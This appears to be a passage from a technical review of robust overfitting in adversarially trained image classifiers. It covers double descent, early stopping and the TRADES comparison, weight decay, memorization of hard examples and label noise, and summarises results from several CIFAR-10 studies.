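Deep networks trained without attacks sometimes depart from the textbook account of overfitting, in which test accuracy rises as a model becomes more complex and then falls for good. Their test accuracy instead rises, falls and then rises again. Researchers call this double descent because they usually plot test error, which falls twice. The pattern can appear across networks of increasing size, each trained to the end (model-wise double descent), or over the training of a single network (epoch-wise double descent).

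Rice and colleagues found model-wise double descent in adversarially trained networks. As they widened the network, robust accuracy at the end of training fell, then rose again from a width factor of about 5. The dip came well before the network was large enough to fit all the attacked training images, whereas in ordinary training it usually comes at the size where a network can only just fit its training data. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint kept improving with width.

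Rice and colleagues used this result to argue that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. Beyond the dip in the double descent curve, widening the network improved robust accuracy, while training for longer reduced it at every width. Both changes can count as making a model more complex, so they should have had similar effects if complexity were all that mattered.

This shows that width and training time aren't interchangeable within a run of ordinary length. Nearly all of those runs stopped at 200 epochs, so a second rise in the epoch-wise curve might have appeared with longer training.

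Dong, Liu and Shang gave it that time. They trained Wide ResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and the usual budget of 8/255, for more than 1,000 epochs, and the results depended on size:

- The large network, a WRN-28-5, showed the usual peak and fall, and after about 1,000 epochs its robust test accuracy began to rise again.
- The medium network peaked and fell without recovering, which is the textbook curve.
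- The small network improved throughout, and never overfitted.

They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of epoch-wise double descent, and that earlier runs were too short to reveal the rest. The same three patterns occur in ordinary training on noisy labels, which supports the comparison. The results from the small network also show that robust overfitting requires enough capacity, although in the width sweep, making an already large network larger doesn't remove it.

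The run differed from the standard one in important ways besides its length, with the learning rate held at 0.1 and no weight decay. In further experiments lasting 1,000 epochs, Dong, Liu and Shang saw the second rise with cosine and cyclic schedules, and in a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 as well as the Wide ResNet, although it came later in the VGG-11. They didn't see it with the piecewise schedule, which dropped the rate at epochs 100 and 500, and they suggest that the very small learning rate late in training delays the rise. That is plausible, but 1,000 epochs are too few to tell whether the rise was delayed or would never come. The medium network's curve is similarly ambiguous, and could be either a complete textbook curve or the first part of a slower double descent.

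The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rice and colleagues are right that, over the lengths people normally train for, more epochs hurt and more width helps. Dong, Liu and Shang showed that the harm isn't permanent for some networks and schedules. Very long training still isn't a practical remedy. A thousand epochs take five times as much computation as the standard run, and a second rise in robustness is useful only if it exceeds the first peak, which the network reached with far less training.

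Work on ordinary training gives some reason to doubt that it would. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) analysed a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Epoch-wise double descent appeared only when the training data contained more than a critical amount of noise. Above a second, higher level of noise, stopping early remained effective despite the later recovery. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) also points to noise. It reproduced epoch-wise double descent in ordinary training, then replaced the fixed training labels with targets that changed during training. Test error fell steadily once the targets began to change, at epoch 40. If attacked images behave like noisy data, these results would explain why ordinary training on clean images shows no such dip while adversarial training does. Both results come from training without attacks, however, so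 the link remains an analogy.

At larger scale, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* compares runs of 50 to 400 epochs, and of 100 to 800 epochs with additional images. Longer training didn't help, and going from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points. The comparison uses each run's best checkpoint, so it would have revealed a second rise only if that rise had passed the first peak, and none did. These results don't contradict Dong, Liu and Shang, because the runs used a piecewise schedule and ended long before epoch 1,000. They do show that a longer run can have a slightly lower peak, and choosing the best checkpoint can't recover that loss.

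## Early stopping and the defences it matched

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out images instead of the final one. In ordinary deep learning this rarely matters much, because the best checkpoint tends to be among the last. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, early stopping raised robust accuracy about as much as the best new training method of the time, and that this method had also benefited from early stopping.

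### The comparison with TRADES

Zhang and colleagues had reported that their method, TRADES, reached a robust accuracy of 56.6% under 20-step PGD, 9.6 points more than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers generally credited the gain to the new objective.

But training had stopped at a different stage for each network. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. The TRADES schedule is 100 epochs long, but the released code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, robust test accuracy was highest right after that drop, so the TRADES code stops at or very near the peak.

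Rice and colleagues then gave PGD training the same advantage by taking the best checkpoint of a PGD-trained Wide ResNet, which they tested with the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. Its robust accuracy was 57.7%, about a percentage point above the published TRADES figure. They describe the two architectures as the same, but they report a depth of 28 layers and Zhang and colleagues report 34. If the PGD-trained network was shallower, the difference in depth probably favoured TRADES.

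Finally, they trained TRADES for the full 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and then fell to 49.4%, close to the final robust accuracy of PGD training. Their PGD attack lowers robust accuracy by about one point more than the one in the TRADES code. Under their attack, TRADES and PGD training differ by 1.8 points at the best checkpoint and 0.8 points at the final one, far less than either method loses between the two checkpoints.

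### How much of the gain was real

Most of the 9.6 points therefore didn't come from the TRADES objective. In their abstract, Rice and colleagues make the broader claim that early stopping matches the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements". They reran only TRADES among the methods meant to beat PGD training, so the broader claim depends on TRADES having been the strongest.

Stopping time wasn't the only difference between the two methods, however. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings of 21 published methods on CIFAR-10. Training lasted anywhere from 30 to 300 epochs, and weight decay took three different values. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues then trained a WRN-34-10 with each method at both values and took the best checkpoint each time:

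| Weight decay | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | PGD | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0002 | TRADES | 84.50% | 54.60% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | PGD | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.0005 | TRADES | 84.04% | 57.41% | 53.83% |

Rice and colleagues compared PGD training at the higher weight decay with TRADES at the lower one, and PGD training does better under those settings. At equal weight decay, TRADES is 1.6 to 2.2 points more accurate under AutoAttack but 1.6 to 2.0 points less accurate on clean data. So part of the effect that seemed to come from early stopping came from weight decay.

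*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* also contradicts Rice and colleagues on this point. With early stopping for both methods and a stronger set of attacks, TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy and PGD training 50.80%. The PGD figure is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. TRADES again had lower clean accuracy, 82.74% against 84.85%. With additional training images, TRADES kept about the same lead in robust accuracy, 59.45% to 58.41%.

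*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reported a smaller lead for TRADES, whose best checkpoint beat that of PGD training by 0.2 points under 20-step PGD and 0.5 under AutoAttack. PGD training was slightly ahead under FGSM and under SPSA, an attack that only queries the network. PGD training is also slightly ahead on the AutoAttack leaderboard, but its entry there, from Rice and colleagues, is a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide as the TRADES network.

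TRADES probably improves robustness by one or two points and lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The gain is useful but far smaller than the one in the original comparison.

Whether MART outperforms PGD training depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, MART's best checkpoint was 2.5 points ahead of PGD training under 20-step PGD and 1.5 points behind under AutoAttack. A large MART network in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* had 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the stronger attacks. A defence can therefore match another's published PGD accuracy without matching its robustness. A comparison from early 2020 also cannot show whether early stopping matches later methods.

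### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

For the comparison with TRADES, Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. This leaks information from the test set, which is meant to estimate accuracy on new images. The highest of 200 measurements will tend to come from a checkpoint that happens to do better on the test images than it would on new ones.

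Reporting the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy can overstate robustness. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 53%, each measurement has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If ten checkpoints near the peak were equally robust and their measurement errors were independent, the highest measurement would on average be almost 0.8 points too high. The real bias should be smaller because neighbouring checkpoints misclassify many of the same images, but it could still matter when two methods differ by only a point.

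To avoid choosing a checkpoint on test data, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a ResNet-18 on the rest and measured its robust accuracy on the held-out images during training. In this run, the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, only 0.2 points below the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

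A validation set of 1,000 images gives only a rough estimate of robust accuracy. That is enough here because robust accuracy falls by several points after the peak, and because much of the sampling error is the same at every epoch. The set is too small to reliably rank two checkpoints a fraction of a point apart, but the choice between them hardly matters. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* uses a similar procedure, with 1,024 held-out images and 40-step PGD. For each setting, it trains two networks and keeps the one that does better on the held-out images.

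Measuring when the network peaks is also safer than copying a stopping epoch from another paper. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks peaked about halfway through training, but a WRN-28-10 trained on a similar schedule in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* peaked after about 75 minutes of a 90-minute run.

Early stopping also depends on the attack used for validation. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES sometimes produces networks with far higher accuracy under PGD on validation images than under AutoAttack on test images. This was more likely with small batches, a low β, a high learning rate or more classes. In some of these runs the gap later returned to normal, so a single run can contain checkpoints with and without inflated PGD accuracy, and choosing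 by PGD accuracy would favour the inflated ones.

A similar problem arises when a network must withstand attacks under several norms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) studies this case with Muon, a recent alternative to the usual gradient-step rule. Muon made fast early progress but didn't prevent robust overfitting. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by union accuracy, which is the share of validation images that the network classifies correctly under all the attacks, rather than by clean accuracy or single-norm accuracy.

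### Penalties, augmentation and extra data

Rice and colleagues also tested five common remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, tuning the strength of those that were adjustable. Two of them penalize large weights. An l-1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and an l-2 penalty does the same with their squares. The standard set-up's weight decay is already a mild l-2 penalty, and they tried strengths up to 10,000 times greater.

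Two other remedies alter the training images. Cutout blanks out a random square, which worked best at 14 pixels a side. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. The fifth adds 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection and uses an ordinary classifier to label them. These made up half of every batch, so each epoch took twice as much computation.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint that did best on the validation images. For the other methods, it means the average over the last five epochs.

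| Method | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Fall in points | Clean accuracy, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation images | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 81.8 → 81.8 |
| l-1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 4.4 | 84.6 → 84.1 |
| l-2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 | 8.8 | 85.1 → 84.3 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 2.1 | 83.6 → 83.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 2.8 | 81.0 → 76.7 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 59.8 | 52.9 | 6.9 | 82.8 → 77.0 |

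The fall given here for the l-2 penalty corrects an error in the paper. The main table repeats the final error rate, 55.2, in the column for the difference, which should be 8.8. A longer table in the appendix has the right difference but a final error rate of 51.4, which is inconsistent with that difference.

None of the five remedies finished above early stopping's 53.1%. The l-2 penalty barely helped, since it ended at about 44%, roughly the same as the unmodified ResNet-18 in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, which was tested under a slightly different attack. Much stronger penalties closed the gap between training and test accuracy, but only by preventing the network from fitting either set well.

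Cutout slowed the decline in robust accuracy, and larger patches slowed it more, but accuracy still fell steadily in every run. With mixup, robust test accuracy was noisy but tended to rise throughout training, so the 2.8-point difference comes partly from comparing an unusually good epoch with an average one. Mixup did prevent some of the overfitting, but it substantially lowered clean accuracy.

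Noise also explains most of the 6.9 points for extra data. Even after training accuracy had levelled off, robust test accuracy ranged over almost 10 points from epoch to epoch around a fairly flat trend, so keeping a good checkpoint matters here even without robust overfitting. Extra data with early stopping was also the only combination that clearly beat early stopping alone. Its best accuracy may be somewhat too high because it was picked from a noisy curve on test data, but the gain is real. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* found a gain of 7.6 points with extra images and checkpoints chosen on validation data.

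*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* retested both penalties, as well as cutout and mixup, and again none beat early-stopped PGD training. Later researchers did beat it with data augmentation.

### Objections to early stopping

The most robust checkpoint usually doesn't have the highest clean accuracy, but the difference in clean accuracy is often small. It was only half a point in Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run. Choosing by clean accuracy can reduce robust accuracy by much more. In Pang and colleagues' experiments with PGD training, changing the weight decay moved clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points and robust accuracy by about 7. The setting with the highest clean accuracy was 4.5 points less robust than the most robust setting.

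A more serious objection is that early stopping leaves the network undertrained. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares a ResNet-18 stopped around epoch 100 with one trained for 200 epochs. The stopped network classified only about 60% of the attacked training images correctly, at least 20 percentage points fewer than the network trained for 200 epochs. Early stopping thus keeps the robust generalization gap small by keeping training accuracy low. A method that had high training accuracy and a small gap would do better.

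That is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that such a method exists. In an ordinary run, accuracy on test images falls as training accuracy gains its last 20 points. Adversarial weight perturbation is better evidence, because it reached 55.39% where early-stopped PGD training reached 52.79%. The early-stopping peak is a strong baseline, but other methods can exceed it.

A different technique with a similar name stops the attack early, ending PGD on a training image before it has used all its steps. Pang and colleagues tried three versions on a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points. Robust accuracy fell by less than one point under PGD but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone understated the loss.

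### Reporting best and final accuracy

Because of robust overfitting, a single robust accuracy is ambiguous unless the checkpoint is known. Many papers now report robust accuracy at both the best and final checkpoints, which shows whether a method reaches a higher peak or loses less accuracy afterwards. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this for several training methods, choosing the best checkpoint on a held-out validation set. One of them, BETA-AT, is about as robust as the others at the best checkpoint and much more robust at the last. Its advantage is that it avoids the late drop in robust accuracy. A table of final accuracies alone would have made BETA-AT look like a large improvement over early-stopped training.

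*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two recent methods, ReBAT and RPAT++, on a ResNet-18, giving best and final values for clean accuracy, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, accuracy falls from 50.72% to 50.70% for ReBAT and from 51.00% to 50.71% for RPAT++, so robust overfitting has almost disappeared in both. RPAT++'s lead shrinks from 0.28 points to 0.01. Under PGD, ReBAT's final accuracy is higher than its "best" accuracy, 56.03% against 55.77%, so "best" can't mean the highest value on this measure. Papers need to state which images and which attack they used to choose the checkpoint.

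Other papers use only the early-stopped network. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) runs PGD on its validation images after every epoch to decide when to stop, then tests the result with AutoAttack and with APGD, the stronger version of PGD that AutoAttack includes. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* looks for training images that adversarially trained networks consistently get wrong. It evaluates each network at its peak because late in training a network may have memorized some of those images.

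## Memorizing hard examples

One explanation for why early stopping helps is that the network spends the late epochs of training memorizing hard examples. By the first learning-rate drop, it has learned most of what the training images have in common, and it then lowers its loss further by fitting images that follow no general pattern. To classify those images correctly under attack, it has to bend its decision boundary around each one, which can leave other images more vulnerable.

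For memorization of hard examples to explain robust overfitting, networks must be able to fit even arbitrary labels under attack. Some training images must also be hard for any network, so that networks fit them last, and fitting them must lower robust accuracy on other images. The evidence for the last claim is the most disputed.

### Measuring memorization and hardness

A network has memorized a training image if it classifies the image correctly only after training on it. Training a second network without the image tests for this. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the 5,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10. A network trained on all 50,000 images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on these 5,000, while one trained on the other 45,000 got 0%. When they held out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still classified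 many of them correctly under attack.

Hardness is usually a matter of an image's history during training. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) average each image's loss under attack over all epochs and rank the images by the result. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, count correct answers instead. If $f_t$ is the network after epoch $t$ of $T$, their measure for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

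$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{\,t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\,\}\big|$$

Dong, Liu and Shang score each image by the fraction of training epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack, so an image it gets right in 150 of 200 epochs scores 0.75. They call images with low scores low-quality data, which is another term for hard examples.

The easiest CIFAR-10 images of each class look similar. The hardest are more varied, and Liu and colleagues found some that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. But wrong labels can't account for most of the hard images. Dong, Liu and Shang inspected their lowest-scoring images and concluded that these were not simply labelling errors, which are rare in the standard datasets.

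### Fitting random labels

The usual test of a network's capacity to memorize is to replace every training label with a random one. The labels then have no relation to the images, so the network can reach high training accuracy only by memorizing them. Deep networks do this easily in ordinary training.

Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with random labels and a perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and attacked. PGD training failed to converge, although both methods had come close to 100% with the true labels. It still failed when they changed the architecture, the optimizer, the budget or the number of attack steps.

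The same network succeeded with TRADES, so PGD training doesn't fail for lack of capacity. Dong and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. The clean-image loss in the TRADES objective dominates at first, so for about 25 epochs the network memorizes clean images while its robust training accuracy hardly moves. It fits the attacked images only after that. Under PGD training, the network has to fit attacked images with random labels from the start.

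They support this with a theorem. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights θ, and $G(\theta)$ the gradient of the loss under attack. If moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes $g$ by more than $Kd$, then

$$\|G(\theta_1) - G(\theta_2)\| \le \|g(\theta_1) - g(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

When two settings of the weights are nearly identical, the first term on the right is close to zero, but the second stays the same size. After a tiny update, the attack may produce a quite different perturbation, so the next gradient can point in a different direction.

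An upper bound allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they occur, so Dong and colleagues looked for them. When they moved the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction, the gradient changed abruptly for PGD training and more smoothly for TRADES. They then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked loss, gradually raising the attacked share from zero to one. With this change, PGD training did fit the random labels.

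The random-label experiment shows that networks have the capacity to memorize, but it is much more extreme than a normal run. PGD training can't memorize random labels on its own, yet Rice and colleagues saw it lose more robust accuracy than TRADES on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't require a training method that can memorize random labels. Fitting the hard examples in a real dataset may be enough.

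### Which examples are hard, and when networks fit them

The same training images tend to be hard for different networks. This matters because robust overfitting appears in nearly every training run, and hardness that was specific to one run would explain it poorly. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The Kendall coefficient between the rankings was 0.85. Ignoring ties, this coefficient is 1 if the rankings put every pair of images in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs, so 0.85 means agreement on more than 92% of pairs. Two networks with different architectures gave a similar result.

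*Data Quality Matters* also reports consistent hardness rankings across PGD training, TRADES and MART, and across a ResNet-18, a VGG-19 and a Wide ResNet. The scores themselves varied a lot between set-ups, so hardness is relative to the rest of the dataset. The agreement between networks shows that hardness comes largely from the data, but it doesn't explain what makes an image hard. Dong and colleagues suspect that one-hot labels are wrong for some attacked images.

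Networks fit hard examples last partly by definition, because an image whose loss stays high for most of training has a high average loss and so counts as hard. The timing is more informative. Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups by hardness and tracked each group's loss in a ResNet-18. The loss fell fastest for the easiest group early in training and for the harder groups late in training, while robust test accuracy was declining.

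Lee and colleagues found that when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change. Both the rise and the fall were larger with larger perturbation budgets. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only marginally after the learning rate dropped.

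But the drop in the learning rate affects everything the network learns, so the two changes could have a common cause. Experiments that change the training images are better evidence.

### Training without the hard examples

*Data Quality Matters* split CIFAR-10 into an easier and a harder half, each with the same number of images per class, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. Robust accuracy was high on the easier half and hardly fell late in training. On the harder half it was much lower, and robust overfitting was pronounced. A smaller training set would normally make overfitting worse, so the result for the easier half is strong evidence that the choice of images matters.

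Dong, Liu and Shang then removed images in steps, hardest first, and retrained the network from scratch each time. On CIFAR-10, the late fall in robust accuracy disappeared once they had removed about 30% of the images for PGD training or 50% for TRADES, but it remained when they removed the same number at random. With PGD training, they could discard up to 40% of CIFAR-10, or 60% of CIFAR-100, and lose less than a percentage point of peak robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

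Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of 10,000 images. Robust test accuracy didn't fall with the easiest images, but it did with a random subset, and PGD training failed on the hardest. Lee and colleagues report a similar experiment with a WRN-28-10. Adversarial training on the 10,000 easiest images gave 39.56% robust accuracy, while training on the 10,000 hardest gave 8.68%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. The hardest images were still useful for ordinary training, which gave 77.60% clean accuracy with them and 78.46% with the easiest.

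Removing hard examples from the full dataset has a smaller effect. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training without the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, and training without the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. They measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack, which, like AutoAttack, is designed for reliable testing. Clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70% without the hardest images.

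In another experiment, 5,000 training images received random labels. Robust test accuracy declined throughout training when these were the easiest images, but its curve looked much like that of a normal run when they were the hardest. The correct labels of the hardest examples apparently contribute very little to robustness.

However, removing hard examples is a crude remedy. Robust accuracy began to decline once Lee and colleagues had removed more than about 20% of the images, and the best amount to remove depended on the budget. Liu and colleagues found that the network kept improving as they added harder and harder images to the easiest ones, provided they stopped training early. Hard examples can therefore be useful, and the damage seems to come from fitting them too closely.

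Lee and colleagues tested this by softening labels instead of removing images. Robust accuracy was 51.99% when they softened all labels equally and 54.03% when they concentrated the same average amount of softening on the hard images. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a faster form of adversarial training, where giving hard examples less weight raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%.

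The choice of attack matters particularly here, because hard examples can inflate robust accuracy under PGD. GAIRAT, for example, gives more weight during training to images that PGD can make the network misclassify in a few steps. In *Data Quality Matters*, its robust accuracy was 59.51% under 10-step PGD, compared with 52.07% for PGD training, but under AutoAttack it was only 32.34%, compared with 48.12% for PGD training.

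### How hard examples could distort the boundary

The removal experiments show that hard examples do harm, but not how. They may do some of this harm by changing the decision boundary near more typical images. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy on typical images fell only after epoch 100, when the network began to fit more of the atypical ones. Fitting atypical images improved clean accuracy on similar test images but hardly improved robustness. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes a distinction between harmful atypical images, which lower accuracy on typical ones, and benign ones, which don't.

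Liu and colleagues proved a version of the argument for a linear classifier with two classes. The images of each class are scattered around a centre, and the centres lie on either side of the origin along a fixed direction. Group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data, and its centres are a distance $r_k$ from the origin. A small $r_k$ means that the classes overlap and the group is hard. If the classifier trains only on a group with distance $r$, and has many more input dimensions than training images, its error under an l-2 attack on the whole mixture is

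$$R(r,\epsilon) = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r) - \epsilon\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $g(r)$ measures how closely the learned direction matches the true one. Harder training data gives a smaller $g(r)$ and so a larger error.

Attacks widen the accuracy gap between training on easy data and training on hard data. Suppose the test images all have $r_k = 2$, and that $g$ is 0.9 after training on easy data and 0.6 after training on hard data. Without an attack, accuracy is 96.4% and 88.5%, a difference of 7.9 points. With an attack budget of 0.5, it is 90.3% and 75.8%, a difference of 14.5 points. This fits the observation that robust overfitting is worse at larger budgets, but the theorem compares finished classifiers and doesn't describe a fall in robust accuracy during training.

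For non-linear networks, Liu and colleagues studied the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. A network with a large constant can be easier to attack. They derived a lower bound on it that increases with

$$\gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C$$

where σ² is the uncertainty of the labels given the images, $h$ describes how much the output can vary within the budget, and $C$ is the training error under attack. The bound is higher for harder data and larger budgets, and it rises as training reduces $C$. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), presenting the work at the machine-learning conference ICML, take this last property as the link to overfitting.

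The exact Lipschitz constant is impractical to compute for a deep network, so they estimated an upper limit. At a budget of 8/255, this limit was 39 times higher after training on the 10,000 hardest images than on the 10,000 easiest. But the limit also rose during training on the easiest images, where robust test accuracy didn't fall, so a rising Lipschitz constant is not enough to produce robust overfitting.

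Lee and colleagues built a simpler model in which every additional hard example lowers robust accuracy. The result depends heavily on the assumption that hard examples contain no feature that survives an attack on new images. But they also found that removing too many images does harm, which suggests that real datasets don't divide cleanly into examples with such features and examples without them.

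### The case against small-loss examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and left images out according to their current loss under attack. Leaving out small-loss images from the beginning of training prevented robust overfitting, but leaving out large-loss images from epoch 100 didn't. They found the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with an l-2 budget, and with a WRN-34-10.

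They therefore attribute robust overfitting to small-loss examples. In their explanation, the network becomes more robust during training while the attack's budget stays fixed. The attack then becomes too weak to make some images difficult, and training on those images does harm.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose an image has a loss of 2.5 for the first 120 epochs and 0.3 for the remaining 80. Its average loss is 1.62, so Liu and colleagues may well rank it among the hard examples. But from epoch 121, Yu and colleagues would count it as a small-loss example, along with images whose loss has been 0.3 since early in training.

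Yu and colleagues separated these two kinds of small-loss example and found that the fall came mainly from images whose loss became small after the learning rate dropped, not from those whose loss was already small. There are many such images. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40% after the drop. Under the memorization argument, images that a network fits only late in training are also the ones expected to do harm.

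In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) found the same distinction in ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Removing images on which the network had recently become confident raised final accuracy from 95.16% to 95.58%, while removing those on which it had long been confident lowered accuracy to 94.43%.

The way the groups removed images also matters:

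| Source | Basis for removal | Images removed | Start of removal | Late fall in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Quality Matters* | History under attack, from earlier runs | Hardest 30% | Start of training | Vanished |
| Yu and colleagues | Current loss under attack | Large-loss | Epoch 100 | Remained |
| Yu and colleagues | Current loss under attack | Small-loss | Start of training | Vanished |
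| Lin and colleagues | Current loss on the clean image | Small-loss | Epoch 100 | Shrank under PGD, grew under AutoAttack |

A rule based on current loss drops an image when its loss falls below a threshold and can bring it back when the loss rises, so the set of dropped images can change during training. The rule stops the network from fitting any image closely, including the hard ones. Yu and colleagues' training method MLCAT uses a threshold of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the true class. Success with such a rule is consistent with both explanations.

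They also found that leaving out large-loss images at epoch 100 did not reduce the fall, which is harder to reconcile with the argument that memorizing hard examples causes it. Perhaps this removal missed images of intermediate loss, which the network was about to fit. *Data Quality Matters* had to remove almost a third of the dataset to eliminate the fall, and smaller removals left some of it.

Dong and colleagues' results with Co-teaching suggest that large-loss examples do matter. Co-teaching trains two networks together, and each selects small-loss images for the other. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.11 points with this method, compared with 5.90 for PGD training. Co-teaching normally begins filtering in the first epochs, which may explain why it worked when removing large-loss examples at epoch 100 didn't, though using two networks could also have helped.

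Removing small-loss examples looks less effective under stronger attacks. When Lin and colleagues removed them starting at epoch 100, final robust accuracy rose from 45.16% to 52.52% under 20-step PGD but fell from 42.70% to 32.90% under AutoAttack. The drop from best to final checkpoint under AutoAttack also grew, from 5.3 points to 10.0. Similarly, one version of MLCAT, which scales up small losses, held steady at about 56.9% under PGD but reached no more than 28.12% under AutoAttack. A second version, which perturbs the weights to raise small losses, worked under both attacks and finished at 50.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.08% for PGD training.

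The two sets of findings are compatible if most of the harm comes from examples that stay hard for much of training before the network fits them closely. This is the most plausible reading, but the case for it would be stronger if the late-fitted images in Yu and colleagues' experiments also ranked among the hardest by average loss. It also leaves open whether these images do harm because the attack on them has become too weak or because what the network learns from them doesn't generalize to new images. Yu's later thesis, *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2024), keeps the finding about small-loss examples but traces the origin of robust overfitting to the unperturbed images and the features that networks learn from them.

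## Labels that no longer fit the perturbed image

Fitting hard examples might do harm because their labels are wrong. The dataset's builders may have mislabelled the original photograph, or the label may suit the original but be too confident for the perturbed copy that the network trains on. Both problems are called label noise, but showing that each occurs takes different evidence, and only the second gets worse as the perturbation budget grows.

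### Mislabelled images in the dataset

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania, Kanade and Torr looked through the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified and found obvious labelling mistakes in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained the ordinary way had fitted the mislabelled examples shown in the paper, while those trained with PGD or TRADES had fitted none of them.

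They also proved that fitting such mistakes makes a classifier vulnerable. Suppose the images form small clusters of radius ρ, each with a single true class, and each training label is flipped with probability η. Given enough training images, every cluster contains at least one flipped label. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly misclassifies that image, and every other image in the cluster is within 2ρ of it. An attack that can move an image by up to 2ρ therefore succeeds on the whole cluster, even if the classifier gets nearly every unperturbed image right. With 100 equally common clusters and η = 1%, about 76,000 training images are enough for every cluster to contain a flipped label with 95% probability.

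Sanyal and colleagues saw this in a toy problem made from noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. The adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training images of the other class. They were rare early in training, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, and became much more common once it had fitted the flipped ones. Later theory supports this. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can greatly increase the error under attack even when the true function is robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem about flipped labels, but finds in experiments that naturally occurring label errors hurt robustness less than uniformly random ones.

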